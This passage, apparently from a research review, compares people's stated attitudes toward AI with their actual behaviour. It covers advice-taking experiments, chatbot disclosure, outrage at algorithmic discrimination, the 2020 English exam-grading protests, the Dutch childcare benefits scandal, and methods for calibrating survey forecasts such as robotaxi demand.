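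Across the reviews, people show more aversion to AI when they judge both a human and an AI than when they judge only one. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, average aversion was 0.38 standard deviations among people who judged both and 0.19 among people who judged one. A survey question such as "Would you prefer a human or an AI?" prompts a comparison that people may never make in daily life. Someone reading a chatbot's answer, for example, usually has no human answer to compare it with.

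### Preferring one adviser and following another

A better test measures people's preferences and behaviour on the same task. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) did this with forecasts of world events. People said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In a second study, they preferred advice that combined the two. But these preferences did not affect how much the advice persuaded them, which depended on how far it was from their own first forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

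*Algorithms in selection decisions*, by Rabinovitch, Budescu and Bereby Meyer, studied people choosing between candidates whose test scores were distorted by irrelevant attributes. Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) report in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* that the participants said they preferred a human adviser to an algorithm but used the advice of both equally.

Kornowicz and Thommes ran a similar experiment. They gave 216 people in Britain 40 tasks. In half, participants judged whether a patient had heart disease, and in the other half, whether the home team had won a football match. They saw 12 facts about each case and gave an answer. If an AI model's advice differed from their answer, they saw the advice and could change their answer. They earned 20 pence for each correct answer.

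The model used only six of the 12 facts. About half of the participants could choose whether an expert, an algorithm or both together would select those facts for each kind of task. They chose both 48 percent of the time, the expert alone 32 percent, and the algorithm alone 20 percent. The researchers assigned the others a method at random. The model actually used the same six facts and gave the same advice regardless of the method.

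When the model disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 45 percent of the time. Neither the selection method nor being allowed to choose it made a clear difference. The kind of task mattered much more, since people switched in 54 percent of medical cases and 38 percent of football cases.

Kornowicz and Thommes conclude that people relied equally on all three methods, but their data are also consistent with a modest difference. Their estimate converts to people switching roughly 4 percentage points more often when an expert had selected the facts than when an algorithm had, with a plausible range from 3 points less often to 11 points more often. A preference for experts could therefore have affected behaviour, though probably less than the 32 to 20 split in people's choices might suggest.

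The participants may have been consistent. They gave up nothing by choosing a method, so even a slight preference for experts could decide the choice. Once they were looking at a patient's blood pressure, they may have cared much less about who had selected the model's inputs than about whether its answer was plausible. The advice was also identical, so trusting the experts' model more would have been a mistake.

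Participants relied equally on every method, but they relied on the model too little. When the model disagreed with participants' first answers, the model was right 62 percent of the time and the participants 38 percent. After seeing the advice, participants were right 47 percent of the time. They would have earned more by always switching to the model's answer, but nobody had told them how accurate it was.

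Whether researchers find aversion may therefore depend on whether they ask people to choose an adviser or give them advice to use. Harvey and De Baets raise this possibility in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* to explain why feedback on accuracy had opposite effects in two groups of studies. When forecasts were based on several pieces of information, such as an applicant's grades and test scores, people preferred algorithms until they got feedback, and then preferred human judgment. When forecasts extended a series of past figures, researchers found the reverse. Most studies in the first group asked people to choose a forecaster, while those in the second measured how much people used advice.

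The difference between choosing and using is not quite the same as the difference between saying and doing, because a choice can also have real consequences. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion in a choice with real money at stake. Their participants, like people answering a survey question, had to think about whether they wanted a human or a machine. In the advice experiments, the source was one detail among many.

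Survey answers are less hostile to AI when the question mentions what people would gain. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked 841 people across three experiments to compare human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial and romantic choices. The decision-makers differed in how much control they left to the person and how good their results were. Both features influenced preferences, and participants showed little sign of rejecting algorithms by default. A survey that asks only about "a decision by AI" leaves respondents to guess how much control they would have and how good the results would be.

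### A story with two possible authors

Fiction is a harder test for AI than forecasting, because many readers care who wrote a story. In 2025, Martin Abel and Reed Johnson of Bowdoin College described an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown. More than 650 people read the first half. The researchers told half of these readers that AI had written it and the rest that Brown had.

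Readers who believed AI had written the story rated it more predictable, less authentic and less evocative. The researchers then measured how much readers wanted to see the ending by asking how much of their $3.50 payment they would give up for it and how long they would spend copying out text to see it. Those who believed AI had written the story offered about as much money and time as the other group.

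Almost 40 percent of participants said afterwards that they would have paid less for a story by AI than for the same story by a human. But those randomly assigned to read a story labeled as AI-written did not, on average, offer less for it. Many readers seem to have misjudged how the label would affect them.

The lower ratings could still matter in a bookshop. By the time these readers made an offer, they had been paid to read half the story and may have wanted to know how it ended. A customer deciding which book to open is not yet curious about the ending, and might pass over one with an AI label. The experiment also compared two labels on the same AI story, so it does not show whether readers would pay as much for AI fiction as for Brown's own work.

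### Waiting for a human agent

The choice is more familiar in customer service, where companies often let people pick between a chatbot and a human. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, gave online participants this choice and made them actually wait. Everyone received the same payment once their request was resolved, so choosing the slower option took more of their time.

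Participants who chose the human had to wait in line, but the human always solved the problem. The chatbot was available immediately but sometimes failed, and the participant then had to wait for a human. Suppose the line for a human takes 10 minutes, the chatbot takes 2 minutes, and it fails half the time. Someone who starts with the chatbot will spend 7 minutes on average (2 + 0.5 × 10), compared with 10 for someone who goes straight to the human.

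Participants chose the chatbot less often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time. Most of this reluctance had nothing to do with AI, since it also appeared when the researchers removed the words and pictures identifying the human and the chatbot, leaving two unnamed options with the same waits and failure rates. People disliked the uncertainty and the prospect of being passed on to a second stage, which Kagan and colleagues call gatekeeper aversion. A company whose customers avoid its chatbot could easily mistake this aversion for distrust of AI.

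The researchers tested separately for algorithm aversion and found none when the two options differed only in their labels. When the chatbot could fail and pass people on, labelling it as a chatbot made people avoid it more, but only if the waits were long.

Labels alone may also have been too weak to provoke a normal reaction. In another version, research assistants played the human agents and talked to participants through a live chat, and aversion to the chatbot increased slightly but clearly. It also increased when the human option required participants to stay physically engaged while the chatbot option required only clicks. Kagan and colleagues warn that experiments relying on a described or labelled AI may underestimate aversion, whereas the usual worry is that people exaggerate their dislike of AI in surveys.

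### When disclosure cut sales

The clearest case of aversion in real purchases comes from *Machines vs. Humans*, a 2019 field experiment by Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu. A financial services company phoned more than 6,200 customers with a sales offer. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to a human caller or a chatbot, and varied whether and when the chatbot revealed that it was a chatbot.

Chatbots sold as much as proficient human workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones when customers were not told they were talking to a chatbot. Telling customers this before the conversation reduced the purchase rate by 79.7 percent.

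The chatbot was just as competent in both cases, but customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. A survey that found people unwilling to buy from a chatbot would have correctly predicted the direction of this effect. The high sales without disclosure do not show that customers accepted chatbots, since those customers had no reason to think they were talking to one.

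Disclosure probably had such a large effect partly because hanging up on a sales call is easy. The customers had not asked for the call and may have had no urgent need for the product. In the advice experiments, by contrast, people wanted the right answer and could earn money by using the AI's help. Customers who learned at the start of the call that they were talking to a chatbot also had nothing else to judge it by, and the effect was smaller when the chatbot disclosed its identity later.

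The size of the drop may not apply to customers today. Disclosure had less effect on people with experience of AI, and far more people have that experience now than in 2019. But customers who have since received many automated calls might hang up even faster. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold for other companies than the 79.7 percent figure.

### Reported trust and money sent to a chatbot

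Trust is harder than preference to compare with behaviour, because no single action corresponds to it. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, measured trust with both ratings and a game played for real money. They had 2,400 people in six countries each chat with one of four versions of the same chatbot. The most humanlike version had a name, used emojis, varied its response speed and behaved warmly. The least humanlike was neutral and factual.

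After the chat, participants received 100 points, which were worth money, and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever they sent, and the chatbot decided how much to return. Someone who sent 40 points would keep 60 and depend on the chatbot to return some of the 120. Sending more is a standard sign of trust in such games.

People found the most humanlike version more human and wrote more messages to it, but they did not send it more points than the least humanlike one. Across the six countries, their reported trust did not clearly rise either. The results for trust ratings and points sent were therefore consistent. This does not show that the two measures are related, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues do not report whether people who gave higher trust ratings also sent more points.

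The survey answers and the choices in the game are likely to be only loosely connected. The survey asked, among other things, whether the chatbot's information was correct, while the game depended on whether it would share money. The researchers had also told participants that the chatbot would try to maximise its own points, so a person could sensibly trust its recipes and still send it nothing.

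Stated design preferences were also a poor guide to trust. In an earlier study by the same team, 76 percent of participants in ten countries said they would prefer a more humanlike AI than the one they had just talked to. A company that followed this preference would have gotten longer conversations, but no more trust by either measure.

### More than a billion users

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Supporters of AI sometimes treat such totals as proof that people do not mean what they say in surveys. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In the same survey, 62 percent said they interacted with AI at least several times a week.

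These two groups must overlap, but perhaps by as little as 12 percent of adults. That would be the case if all of the 38 percent who interacted with AI less often were among the concerned. If every concerned person used AI frequently, the overlap would be 50 percent. The headline figures are consistent with both cases. "AI" here also covers much more than chatbots.

People can worry about AI and still use it without contradicting themselves. The survey asked about AI's growing role in daily life, while a person opening a chatbot is making a narrower decision, such as how to get a letter written. Someone can fear that AI will eliminate jobs and still use it, since refusing would make their own work harder without saving anyone's job. Their vote on AI regulation would be a better measure of that fear than their chat history.

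If publicised harms drove many people away, usage should fall or grow more slowly afterwards. In late August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide, and the case received wide coverage. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 700 million in early August and 800 million in early October. It gained roughly 55 million users a month before August and 50 million a month after, but the figures are too heavily rounded for that difference to be meaningful.

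The lawsuit evidently did not cause a mass departure, but the totals could hide a smaller one. If 35 million of the 700 million users had left because of it and 135 million new ones had joined, the total would still have been 800 million. Researchers would need records of individual accounts to detect this, ideally with information about who had heard of the case. The totals also would not show whether parents had stopped their children from using ChatGPT, or whether people had stopped confiding in it but still used it for homework.

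Many who kept using ChatGPT may never have heard about the lawsuit, just as many Americans had heard nothing about the Uber crash. Many users also live in countries where an American lawsuit gets little attention. To compare a vignette study fairly with usage data, researchers would have to look only at users who knew what had happened.

Convenience can also keep people using a service they dislike. Kagan and colleagues surveyed 400 people, in two rounds, about a recent customer service experience.

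| | Chatbot | Human agent |
|---|---|---|
| Waited less than a minute | 77–79% | 24–33% |
| Got the problem solved | 34–42% | 79–87% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Chatbots failed most of the time and left people less satisfied, but they answered quickly. A company that counted only conversations might conclude its chatbot was popular. Failures could even raise the count, because customers whose problems weren't solved may try again.

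Other people have no practical alternative. A company may make customers go through a chatbot before they can reach a human agent, or an employer may require staff to use an AI tool. A student whose classmates all use ChatGPT may feel unable to stop, like the students in the interviews mentioned earlier who criticised AI's competence but relied on it heavily. Their use shows only which of the available options they prefer, and they could reasonably say in a survey that they would like better ones.

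Finally, people can change how they use a chatbot without using it less. In the study of safety messages, some participants became more cautious while their trust ratings stayed the same. A user who has read that chatbots invent facts might sensibly start checking every answer, but weekly user totals would not show this change.

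## Outrage at algorithms in surveys and in England's 2020 exam grading

In most vignette studies, people are less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible than when a person is. Yet in August 2020, English teenagers protested against a statistical model that had lowered their exam grades, and the government abandoned it four days after the results came out. The experiments compare one person's anger at an algorithm with another person's anger at a human, so the protests do not refute them. Whether people protest also depends on how many others have the same grievance and whether they can find each other.

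### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

Amazon built a program to screen job applications and found that it penalised CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company scrapped the program and said it had never used it. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues based a vignette on the case in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022). Two of the researchers, Bigman and Gray, had earlier given people the option of equal treatment, which the Moral Machine lacked.

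Participants read about AeonTech, an invented technology company that hires almost no women although many apply. An audit traces the problem to the first stage of hiring, in which each application gets one to five stars. In one version an HR specialist systematically gives women fewer stars, and in the other a self-learning algorithm does.

In the main experiment, 770 Americans rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were by the discrimination. On a scale from 0 to 100, their ratings averaged 73 when the HR specialist was responsible and 61 when the algorithm was, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. The difference among the first 240 people could have been due to chance, so the researchers recruited more. The result held after they corrected for testing it twice.

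Five more experiments, on discrimination by race, age or gender, produced gaps of 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The largest gap came from the smallest sample, 122 people. The smallest gap came from 1,503 people chosen to roughly resemble the British population, and is probably the best guide to public opinion. In that sample, men were clearly less outraged by the algorithm, while the difference among women was smaller and could have been chance.

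Bigman and colleagues think the gap exists because people see less prejudice in an algorithm. Participants also rated whether the HR specialist or the algorithm was sexist and disliked women, with ratings averaging 75 for the specialist and 59 for the algorithm. Statistically, this difference accounted for the whole gap in outrage. But people who are already angry may be quicker to see prejudice, so the researchers also varied the apparent motive by telling some of 783 participants about the company that had programmed the algorithm.

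| Who discriminated | Outrage, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| An HR specialist | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a company hostile to women | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, with no details about its programmers | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a company that treated women equally | 4.96 |

When the programmers seemed sexist, the algorithm caused as much outrage as the human. This is good evidence that motive matters, though some participants may simply have been angry at the programmers' company.

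Another experiment fits the explanation less well. Describing the algorithm as humanlike raised participants' ratings of its prejudice from 46 to 60, but their outrage stayed at 52. After seeing this result, the researchers suggested that people also forgive humanlike machines more easily.

People sometimes see more prejudice in algorithms than in humans. In *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) report four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, but the conference abstract doesn't explain why their results differ.

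### Anger at the company

A company accused of discrimination will care more about people's anger at the company than their anger at its software. Bigman and colleagues measured participants' outrage at AeonTech before and after they learned about the discrimination.

| Who screened the applications | Outrage before | Outrage after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR specialist | 11 | 60 | 49 |
| Algorithm | 24 | 65 | 41 |

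The increase was smaller for the algorithm, as the researchers had predicted. But participants already disliked the idea of software screening applicants, so they ended up about equally angry at the company in both versions. A forecast of public backlash would need to use this final level of anger, which gives the company no reason to expect a milder reaction if it uses an algorithm.

The results were similar for 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, who were slightly less outraged by a biased algorithm than by a biased HR specialist. There was no clear difference in how strongly they wanted their company to apologise, investigate or hire more women. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants blamed an AI system's developer and user more when the system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, but did not blame the system itself more.

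People were less willing to hold the company legally liable when the algorithm discriminated than when the HR specialist did. Bigman and colleagues asked 225 men whether AeonTech was liable for intentional discrimination, and agreement averaged 49 out of 100 for the algorithm and 67 for the HR specialist. However, the researchers had told them that the law required proof of intent, so participants who doubted that software could intend anything may have been applying the rule correctly rather than sympathizing with the company.

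### When people are the ones harmed

Most of these participants were judging harm to someone else. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, asked people to consider decisions about themselves, such as how a company resolved a dispute they were involved in. Across six experiments, the 2,794 participants thought an unfavourable decision was fairer, and reacted less negatively to it, when it came from AI than when it came from a human. They saw AI as unemotional, and reminding them that AI can be biased reduced the difference in perceived fairness.

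People from groups that often face discrimination may be less forgiving, depending on how the algorithm works. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, told African American participants about a hospital whose facial recognition system had made mistakes in letting new doctors into the building. When the system disadvantaged Black doctors, participants were less willing to recommend the hospital if the story gave unrepresentative training data as the cause (3.2 out of 7) than if it did not (4.0). The researchers report a similar effect for proxy rules, which judge people by something associated with their group, such as a postcode.

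Sarial-Abi and Giannetti also examined real complaints that older Americans sent to a financial regulator. Among 2,244 complaints that mentioned algorithms, software or computers, those containing words related to discrimination were more negative. This is weak evidence about discrimination, because the search counted any word containing "fair" and would have included complaints that merely cited the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Neither this analysis nor the hospital experiment compared algorithms with humans.

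### How a school's past limited its pupils' grades

English pupils usually take A-level exams at about 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. In March 2020 the government closed schools because of COVID-19 and cancelled that summer's exams. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had teachers estimate each pupil's grade in each subject and rank the pupils from strongest to weakest.

The teachers' grades were much higher overall than earlier years' results. To prevent this grade inflation, Ofqual used a statistical model, which the public came to know as "the algorithm". It was a fixed formula rather than a self-learning system like the one in the AeonTech story.

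For each subject, the model started with the grades a school's pupils had achieved over the previous three years. It adjusted them if the current pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, then assigned the resulting grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them. In large classes, the grades teachers proposed had no effect on a pupil's result.

Suppose 20 pupils at a school take history. Over the past three years, 10 percent of the school's history pupils got an A, 30 percent a B, 40 percent a C and 20 percent a D. Nobody got an A*, the top grade. If the current group did about as well in earlier exams as those pupils had, the model allows two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds, so no pupil can get an A*, whatever they do that year. The teachers give their best pupil an A* and the next three As. The model lowers the best pupil to an A, leaves the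 second with an A, and lowers the third and fourth to Bs.

When a school had only a few pupils in a subject, Ofqual relied partly or entirely on the teachers' grades. Small classes are more common in private schools, so this helped private-school pupils keep generous grades. According to *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), the model tended to lower state-school pupils' grades and was more likely to raise those of private-school pupils.

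### Four days in August

Pupils received their results on Thursday 13 August. In *The algorithm will screw you*, Heaton, Nichele and colleagues (2023) report that 35.6 percent of results were one grade below the teachers' estimates, 3.3 percent two grades below and 0.2 percent three below, or about 39 percent in total.

Many of these pupils would also have missed their teachers' estimates in a normal exam, so 39 percent is too high an estimate of how many the model treated unfairly. But pupils compared their results with what their teachers thought they deserved, and one lower grade could mean losing a university place.

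Pupils then protested for days, accusing the government of class discrimination and shouting "Fuck the algorithm". They had reason to think protesting would work, because Scotland had dropped a similar system two days before the English results. On Monday 17 August, the government and Ofqual withdrew the model's grades and accepted the teachers' grades instead.

### Whom people blamed

Heaton and colleagues studied 18,239 tweets about the model to find out whom people held responsible. Among other things, they looked at whom the grammar presented as acting, which differs between "the algorithm lowered my grade" and "the government lowered my grade." They found that people wrote about the algorithm, the government and Ofqual in ways that suggested responsibility, but rarely blamed the pupils.

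The grammar of a sentence doesn't reliably show who or what the writer blames, since a person can say a bus made them late without thinking the bus did anything wrong. In an earlier analysis of the same tweets, "government" was the leading word in the most prominent topic, which suggests that people were not thinking only about software.

Heaton's team also used software to estimate the mood of the tweets. The mood worsened the day after the results, improved when the government gave way, and worsened sharply on 26 August, when Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had affected their grades. If people had been content to blame the algorithm, his remark might have calmed them. But the software may have counted the word "mutant" as negative, and one program rated the tweets negative overall while another rated them neutral.

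Bhopal and Myers, whose research Heaton and colleagues describe, surveyed 583 pupils who had been due to take A-levels and interviewed another 53. Only 21 percent of those surveyed said they were happy with their results. Pupils from all types of school felt that their individual experiences counted for little or nothing in the model. The survey shows widespread dissatisfaction, but not how much of it was due to the use of an algorithm, since poor results also disappoint pupils in ordinary years.

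Education Secretary Gavin Williamson appeared to blame Ofqual, while Ofqual officials blamed "overly generous teachers". Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned, and Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant in the education department, left his post.

People may also have been judging the government's priorities. In *Is It Fair to be Accurate?* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues, 2026), participants read about companies choosing between an accurate algorithm that was biased by gender and a fairer but less accurate one. Their moral emotions about the choice helped explain whether they would speak well or badly of the company. Ofqual faced a comparable choice between keeping national results steady and assessing each pupil individually.

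### Why the protests do not refute the experiments

The experiments predict that people will be less angry when an algorithm treats them unfairly than when a person does the same thing. Readers of the algorithm version still averaged 61 out of 100 for outrage, which could be more than enough for a protest. To test this prediction on the exam grades, researchers would have needed a second group of pupils whose grades a panel of officials had lowered by the same amounts that summer, but as with most real events, there was no such control group.

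Reactions to an algorithm also depend on the human it is compared with. AeonTech's HR specialist was as biased as its algorithm, whereas the English pupils compared the model with teachers who had given them higher grades. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in several European countries. Those who first thought about discrimination by human recruiters became less worried about discrimination by AI. Pupils thinking about a supportive teacher may have had the opposite reaction.

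The protests are harder to reconcile with Choi and Chao's finding that people accept bad news about themselves more readily from AI. But the pupils' reaction may still fit the experiments' other results. They had heard that the model was biased, and reminders of AI bias reduced AI's advantage in Choi and Chao's research. The model also graded them by their school's record, and Sarial-Abi and Giannetti's participants disliked similar proxy rules. And the pupils could direct their anger at ministers and officials rather than at a formula with no motives.

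Even if using an algorithm reduced each pupil's anger, the effect on the protests could have been small. Suppose a human decision would have led 1 percent of 200,000 affected pupils to protest, and using an algorithm cut that number by a fifth. There would still have been 1,600 protesters instead of 2,000. But if officials had made the same 200,000 decisions evenly over ten years, only about four new people a week would have been willing to protest, too few for a march.

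The English pupils had reasons to act that a participant reading a vignette alone does not have. They all received their grades on the same morning, already knew one another, and could compare results with classmates. They could name the people in charge, and they had an obvious demand because the teachers' grades already existed. They also had a deadline, because universities were filling places.

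Asking participants whether they would protest does not solve the problem. In *When AI is sexist* (Akay, Kanero and Bagci, 2026), 337 people in Turkey and 342 in the United States each read an invented news report about AI discriminating against women, human experts or officials doing so, or an unrelated subject. In both countries, people considered discrimination by AI less threatening to women than discrimination by humans. But the three groups did not clearly differ in their willingness to donate, sign a petition or attend a protest for women's equal treatment.

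Reading about discrimination, whether by AI or by humans, did not clearly increase participants' willingness to act. There was therefore no established effect for AI to weaken, and the results do not show that AI and human discrimination are equally likely to cause protests. Many participants were also willing to act from the start. Turkish women averaged almost 6 out of 7, perhaps partly because killings of women had recently been in the news. Akay and colleagues suggest that the reports may not have made people emotional enough, or convinced them that acting would help.

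Outrage does not always lead to action outside the laboratory either. Dolan (2025), in *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*, describes an analysis of more than a million social media posts linking to petitions on Change.org. Outrage helped the posts spread but did not always lead people to sign the petitions.

### A Dutch scandal that took years to emerge

In the Netherlands, a much more serious injustice caused little public reaction for years. Between about 2005 and 2019, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often made them repay the full benefit because of small mistakes, and some lost their homes. From 2013, the authority selected applications for checks using a self-learning model whose inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

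The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and journalists began to uncover the scale of the problem over the next two years. A parliamentary committee called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party still won the most seats in the election in March 2021.

The long delay is weak evidence that people do not get angry at algorithms, because for most of those years the public did not know that the model existed, and officials, not the model, decided who had to repay. The officials' harsh treatment of parents did not cause mass protests at first either. Families were accused one at a time, and many parents did not know that others had been accused too. Some of them may have been as angry as any English pupil, but they had no shared results day on which to find others in the same position.

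The two cases differ in other ways too. Many of the Dutch parents had low incomes or an immigrant background, and an accusation of fraud made it harder for them to win sympathy. The English pupils included children from families with more influence, and nobody had accused the pupils of anything. An experiment could isolate the effect of discovering fellow victims by giving participants the same unfair result from an algorithm or a person, and telling only some how many others had received it. The researchers could then put those participants in touch with one another and count how many joined a real complaint.

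## Turning survey answers into a forecast of public acceptance

A company deciding how many robotaxis to buy and a city council deciding whether to allow them may both ask for a forecast of public acceptance. The company needs to know how many people will pay for rides. The council also needs to know whether residents will put up with the cars on their streets and whether they will vote out councillors who allowed the cars.

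### Using, tolerating and supporting

| Kind of acceptance | Typical survey question | Behaviour that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Using it | Would you be comfortable riding in a driverless car? | Bookings and repeat bookings by people who have the service available |
| Tolerating it nearby | Would you be comfortable walking or cycling near one? | Complaints, vandalism, and detours to avoid the cars |
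| Supporting it politically | Should governments allow or fund it? | Votes, petitions and submissions to regulators |

Survey answers about the three kinds of acceptance are often similar. Batur and Pendyala found that 24.7 percent of American adults would be comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car and 22 percent would be comfortable walking or cycling near one, while about one in five supported public investment in the technology. Each person's answers also tend to be consistent. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 86 percent of people who considered driverless cars a good idea for society wanted to ride in one, and 89 percent of those who considered them a bad idea did not want to.

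Behaviour can differ more because people make a separate decision in each situation. Someone who would never ride in a robotaxi still has to cross the street in front of one, and a weekly rider can sign a petition to protect taxi drivers' jobs.

San Diego had both opposition and customers in 2026. The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026) reports that the city's transit board filed a protest with the state regulator, seeking some local control over Waymo. Waymo still received final approval in August (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*) and began public rides on 1 September (KGTV, 2026, *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday*). The rides show that some residents wanted the service, but not how a referendum would have gone.

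### Making survey answers more realistic

In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues examined 56 tests of methods for reducing hypothetical bias in choice experiments. About half of the tests compared the answers with more realistic choices, such as purchases with real money. The others only checked whether a method changed the answers, usually by lowering what people said they would pay.

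A lower figure is an improvement only if people had overstated. In one African study, researchers asked how large a payment people would need to join a hygiene programme. Those who had time to think named smaller amounts than those who answered immediately. Real take-up later showed that both groups had named too little, so the extra time made the forecast worse. With AI harms, researchers often don't know whether people overstate or understate their reactions, so they can't assume that reducing stated fear makes the answers more accurate.

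One approach is to give the answers consequences. Economists call a question consequential if respondents believe their answer could influence a decision they care about and could cost them money. In theory, respondents who believe this do best by telling the truth. Researchers can tell respondents that officials will read the results, or pick one of each respondent's choices at random and make that person pay for it.

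Telling people that a survey matters makes more of them believe it, but the effect on their answers is inconsistent. In a study of renewable energy, people who believed more strongly that the survey would influence policy were willing to pay more, while those who believed more strongly that they would have to pay were willing to pay less. Telling people the survey matters can also make answers less accurate. For example, a taxi driver who expects the council to read a robotaxi survey has a reason to overstate his fear of crashes.

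A cheaper approach is for researchers to use a short script before the questions to tell respondents that people often say one thing in surveys and do another, suggest why, and ask them to choose as they would in real life. Economists call this cheap talk. Researchers have tested this method more than any other. It usually lowers what people say they would pay, but studies that compare their answers with real choices have had mixed results. In one food study it reduced the bias without removing it, and in another most of the reductions could have been due to chance. It seems to work better on people who know little about the product, which is encouraging for studies of new technology.

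Some researchers also remind people before each choice that they can reject every option. In one experiment, this reminder changed how many people agreed to pay for a public good but hardly changed how they traded one feature against another. Survey estimates of how many people will pay are wrong more often than estimates of these trade-offs.

Researchers can also ask people how certain they are of each answer, then count only the confident answers. In a 1997 study, promised donations were larger than real ones, but the promises of people who were very certain did not clearly differ from real donations. It is hard to decide how certain people must be for their answers to count. Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would stop using a chatbot after a privacy breach, 30 of them are at least 8 out of 10 sure, and 12 are completely sure. The forecast could be 60, 30 or 12 percent, and researchers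 could tell which is best only by seeing how many people really stop. Haghani and colleagues cite a comparison of three ways to use certainty ratings in choice experiments, which found that using the wrong one can widen the gap between hypothetical and real choices.

Fifer, Rose and Greaves (2014), in *Hypothetical bias in Stated Choice Experiments*, tested cheap talk and certainty ratings against GPS records of how 148 Sydney motorists drove over ten weeks. For the last five weeks, each motorist had a sum of money and lost some of it depending on how far, how fast and at what time of day they drove. The motorists also said in a survey how they would change their driving under such charges, so the researchers could compare each person's answers with their actual driving. Most studies can compare only averages. The survey results were biased, and the researchers concluded that both methods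 could potentially correct the bias.

Haghani and colleagues conclude that no single method solves the problem, but that researchers should always use at least one and preferably a suitable combination. That is sensible advice for studies of what people will buy or would pay to protect the environment, which supplied most of the evidence. Nobody has shown that reminding people to be realistic helps them predict how angry they would be at a company or whether they would join a protest.

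### Calibrating answers with real choices

When some real choices are available, researchers can fit a single model to those choices and the survey answers together. The survey can cover prices that no company has charged yet, while the real choices keep the overall level realistic. According to Haghani and colleagues, surveys can misjudge not only that level but also how strongly people respond to a change. A basic calibration therefore corrects both:

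ln(p / (1 − p)) = c + s × ln(q / (1 − q))

Here q is the share of survey respondents who choose an option, and p is the forecast of the share who will really choose it. The odds are the share who choose something divided by the share who don't, and "ln" is the natural logarithm. Using the logarithm of the odds keeps the forecast between 0 and 100 percent. The constant c moves every forecast up or down, and the scale s strengthens or weakens the effect of a change such as a higher price. If c is 0 and s is 1, the survey needs no correction.

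Suppose 40 percent of respondents say they would take a robotaxi for $15 and 30 percent say they would for $18. A company's records show that only 5 percent of people offered the $15 ride take it. The log-odds for the $15 ride are −0.41 in the survey and −2.94 in the records, so if s is 1, c must be −2.53. The survey's log-odds for the $18 ride are −0.85. Adding c gives −3.38, which converts to a forecast that 3.3 percent of people offered the $18 ride would take it.

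The company should then expect to lose about a third of its riders after the price rise, compared with the quarter that the raw survey suggests. If s were 0.5, the forecast would be about 4 percent and the loss only a fifth. To tell which value of s is right, the company would need to see what people do at two or more prices.

A simpler correction is to divide stated payments by 1.35, the median ratio of stated to actual payments mentioned earlier, but this works only for sums of money. Models that combine survey answers with data on real behavior usually predict better than models based on surveys alone. In a smoking study that Haghani and colleagues describe, correcting the model's constants and scale changed the forecasts substantially.

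The main obstacle is that people have made few real choices about new technologies for researchers to use. A partial solution is to base the hypothetical choices on something the respondent has done. One study asked commuters whether they would switch if their real journey got worse or the alternatives improved. Their answers gave a value of time that matched the one implied by real choices, while a conventional survey gave one that was too low. A robotaxi survey could similarly start from each respondent's last taxi ride.

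Robotaxi companies may already have the records that a calibration needs. In August 2025, 9 percent of American adults told YouGov that they would choose a driverless taxi if cost and convenience were equal, and 78 percent would choose one with a human driver. Waymo has a partnership with Uber in Austin (CultureMap San Antonio, *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident*, 2026), and Uber could record how many customers there accept a driverless car at the same fare and waiting time. The resulting value of c might be wrong for a city where residents are less used to the cars.

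### How comfortable would the public be if more people had ridden?

Some forecasts depend on a question that calibration cannot answer. In the February 2026 Pew survey that Bishop describes, 5 percent of American adults had ridden in a driverless car. Of these riders, 40 percent were extremely or very comfortable with riding in one, compared with 5 percent of non-riders, so the share of all adults who are that comfortable is:

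(0.05 × 40) + (0.95 × 5) = 6.75 percent

This matches the 7 percent that Pew reports. Suppose that in a few years 30 percent of adults have ridden. If the gap between riders and non-riders comes entirely from self-selection, riding changes nobody's mind, and the share of all adults who are very comfortable stays at 6.75 percent. The riders would be more typical of adults overall, and at most 22.5 percent of them would be very comfortable.

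If riding causes the whole gap, new riders become as comfortable as today's riders:

(0.30 × 40) + (0.70 × 5) = 15.5 percent

If riding causes half of the gap, the total is about 11 percent. The same survey is consistent with all three forecasts.

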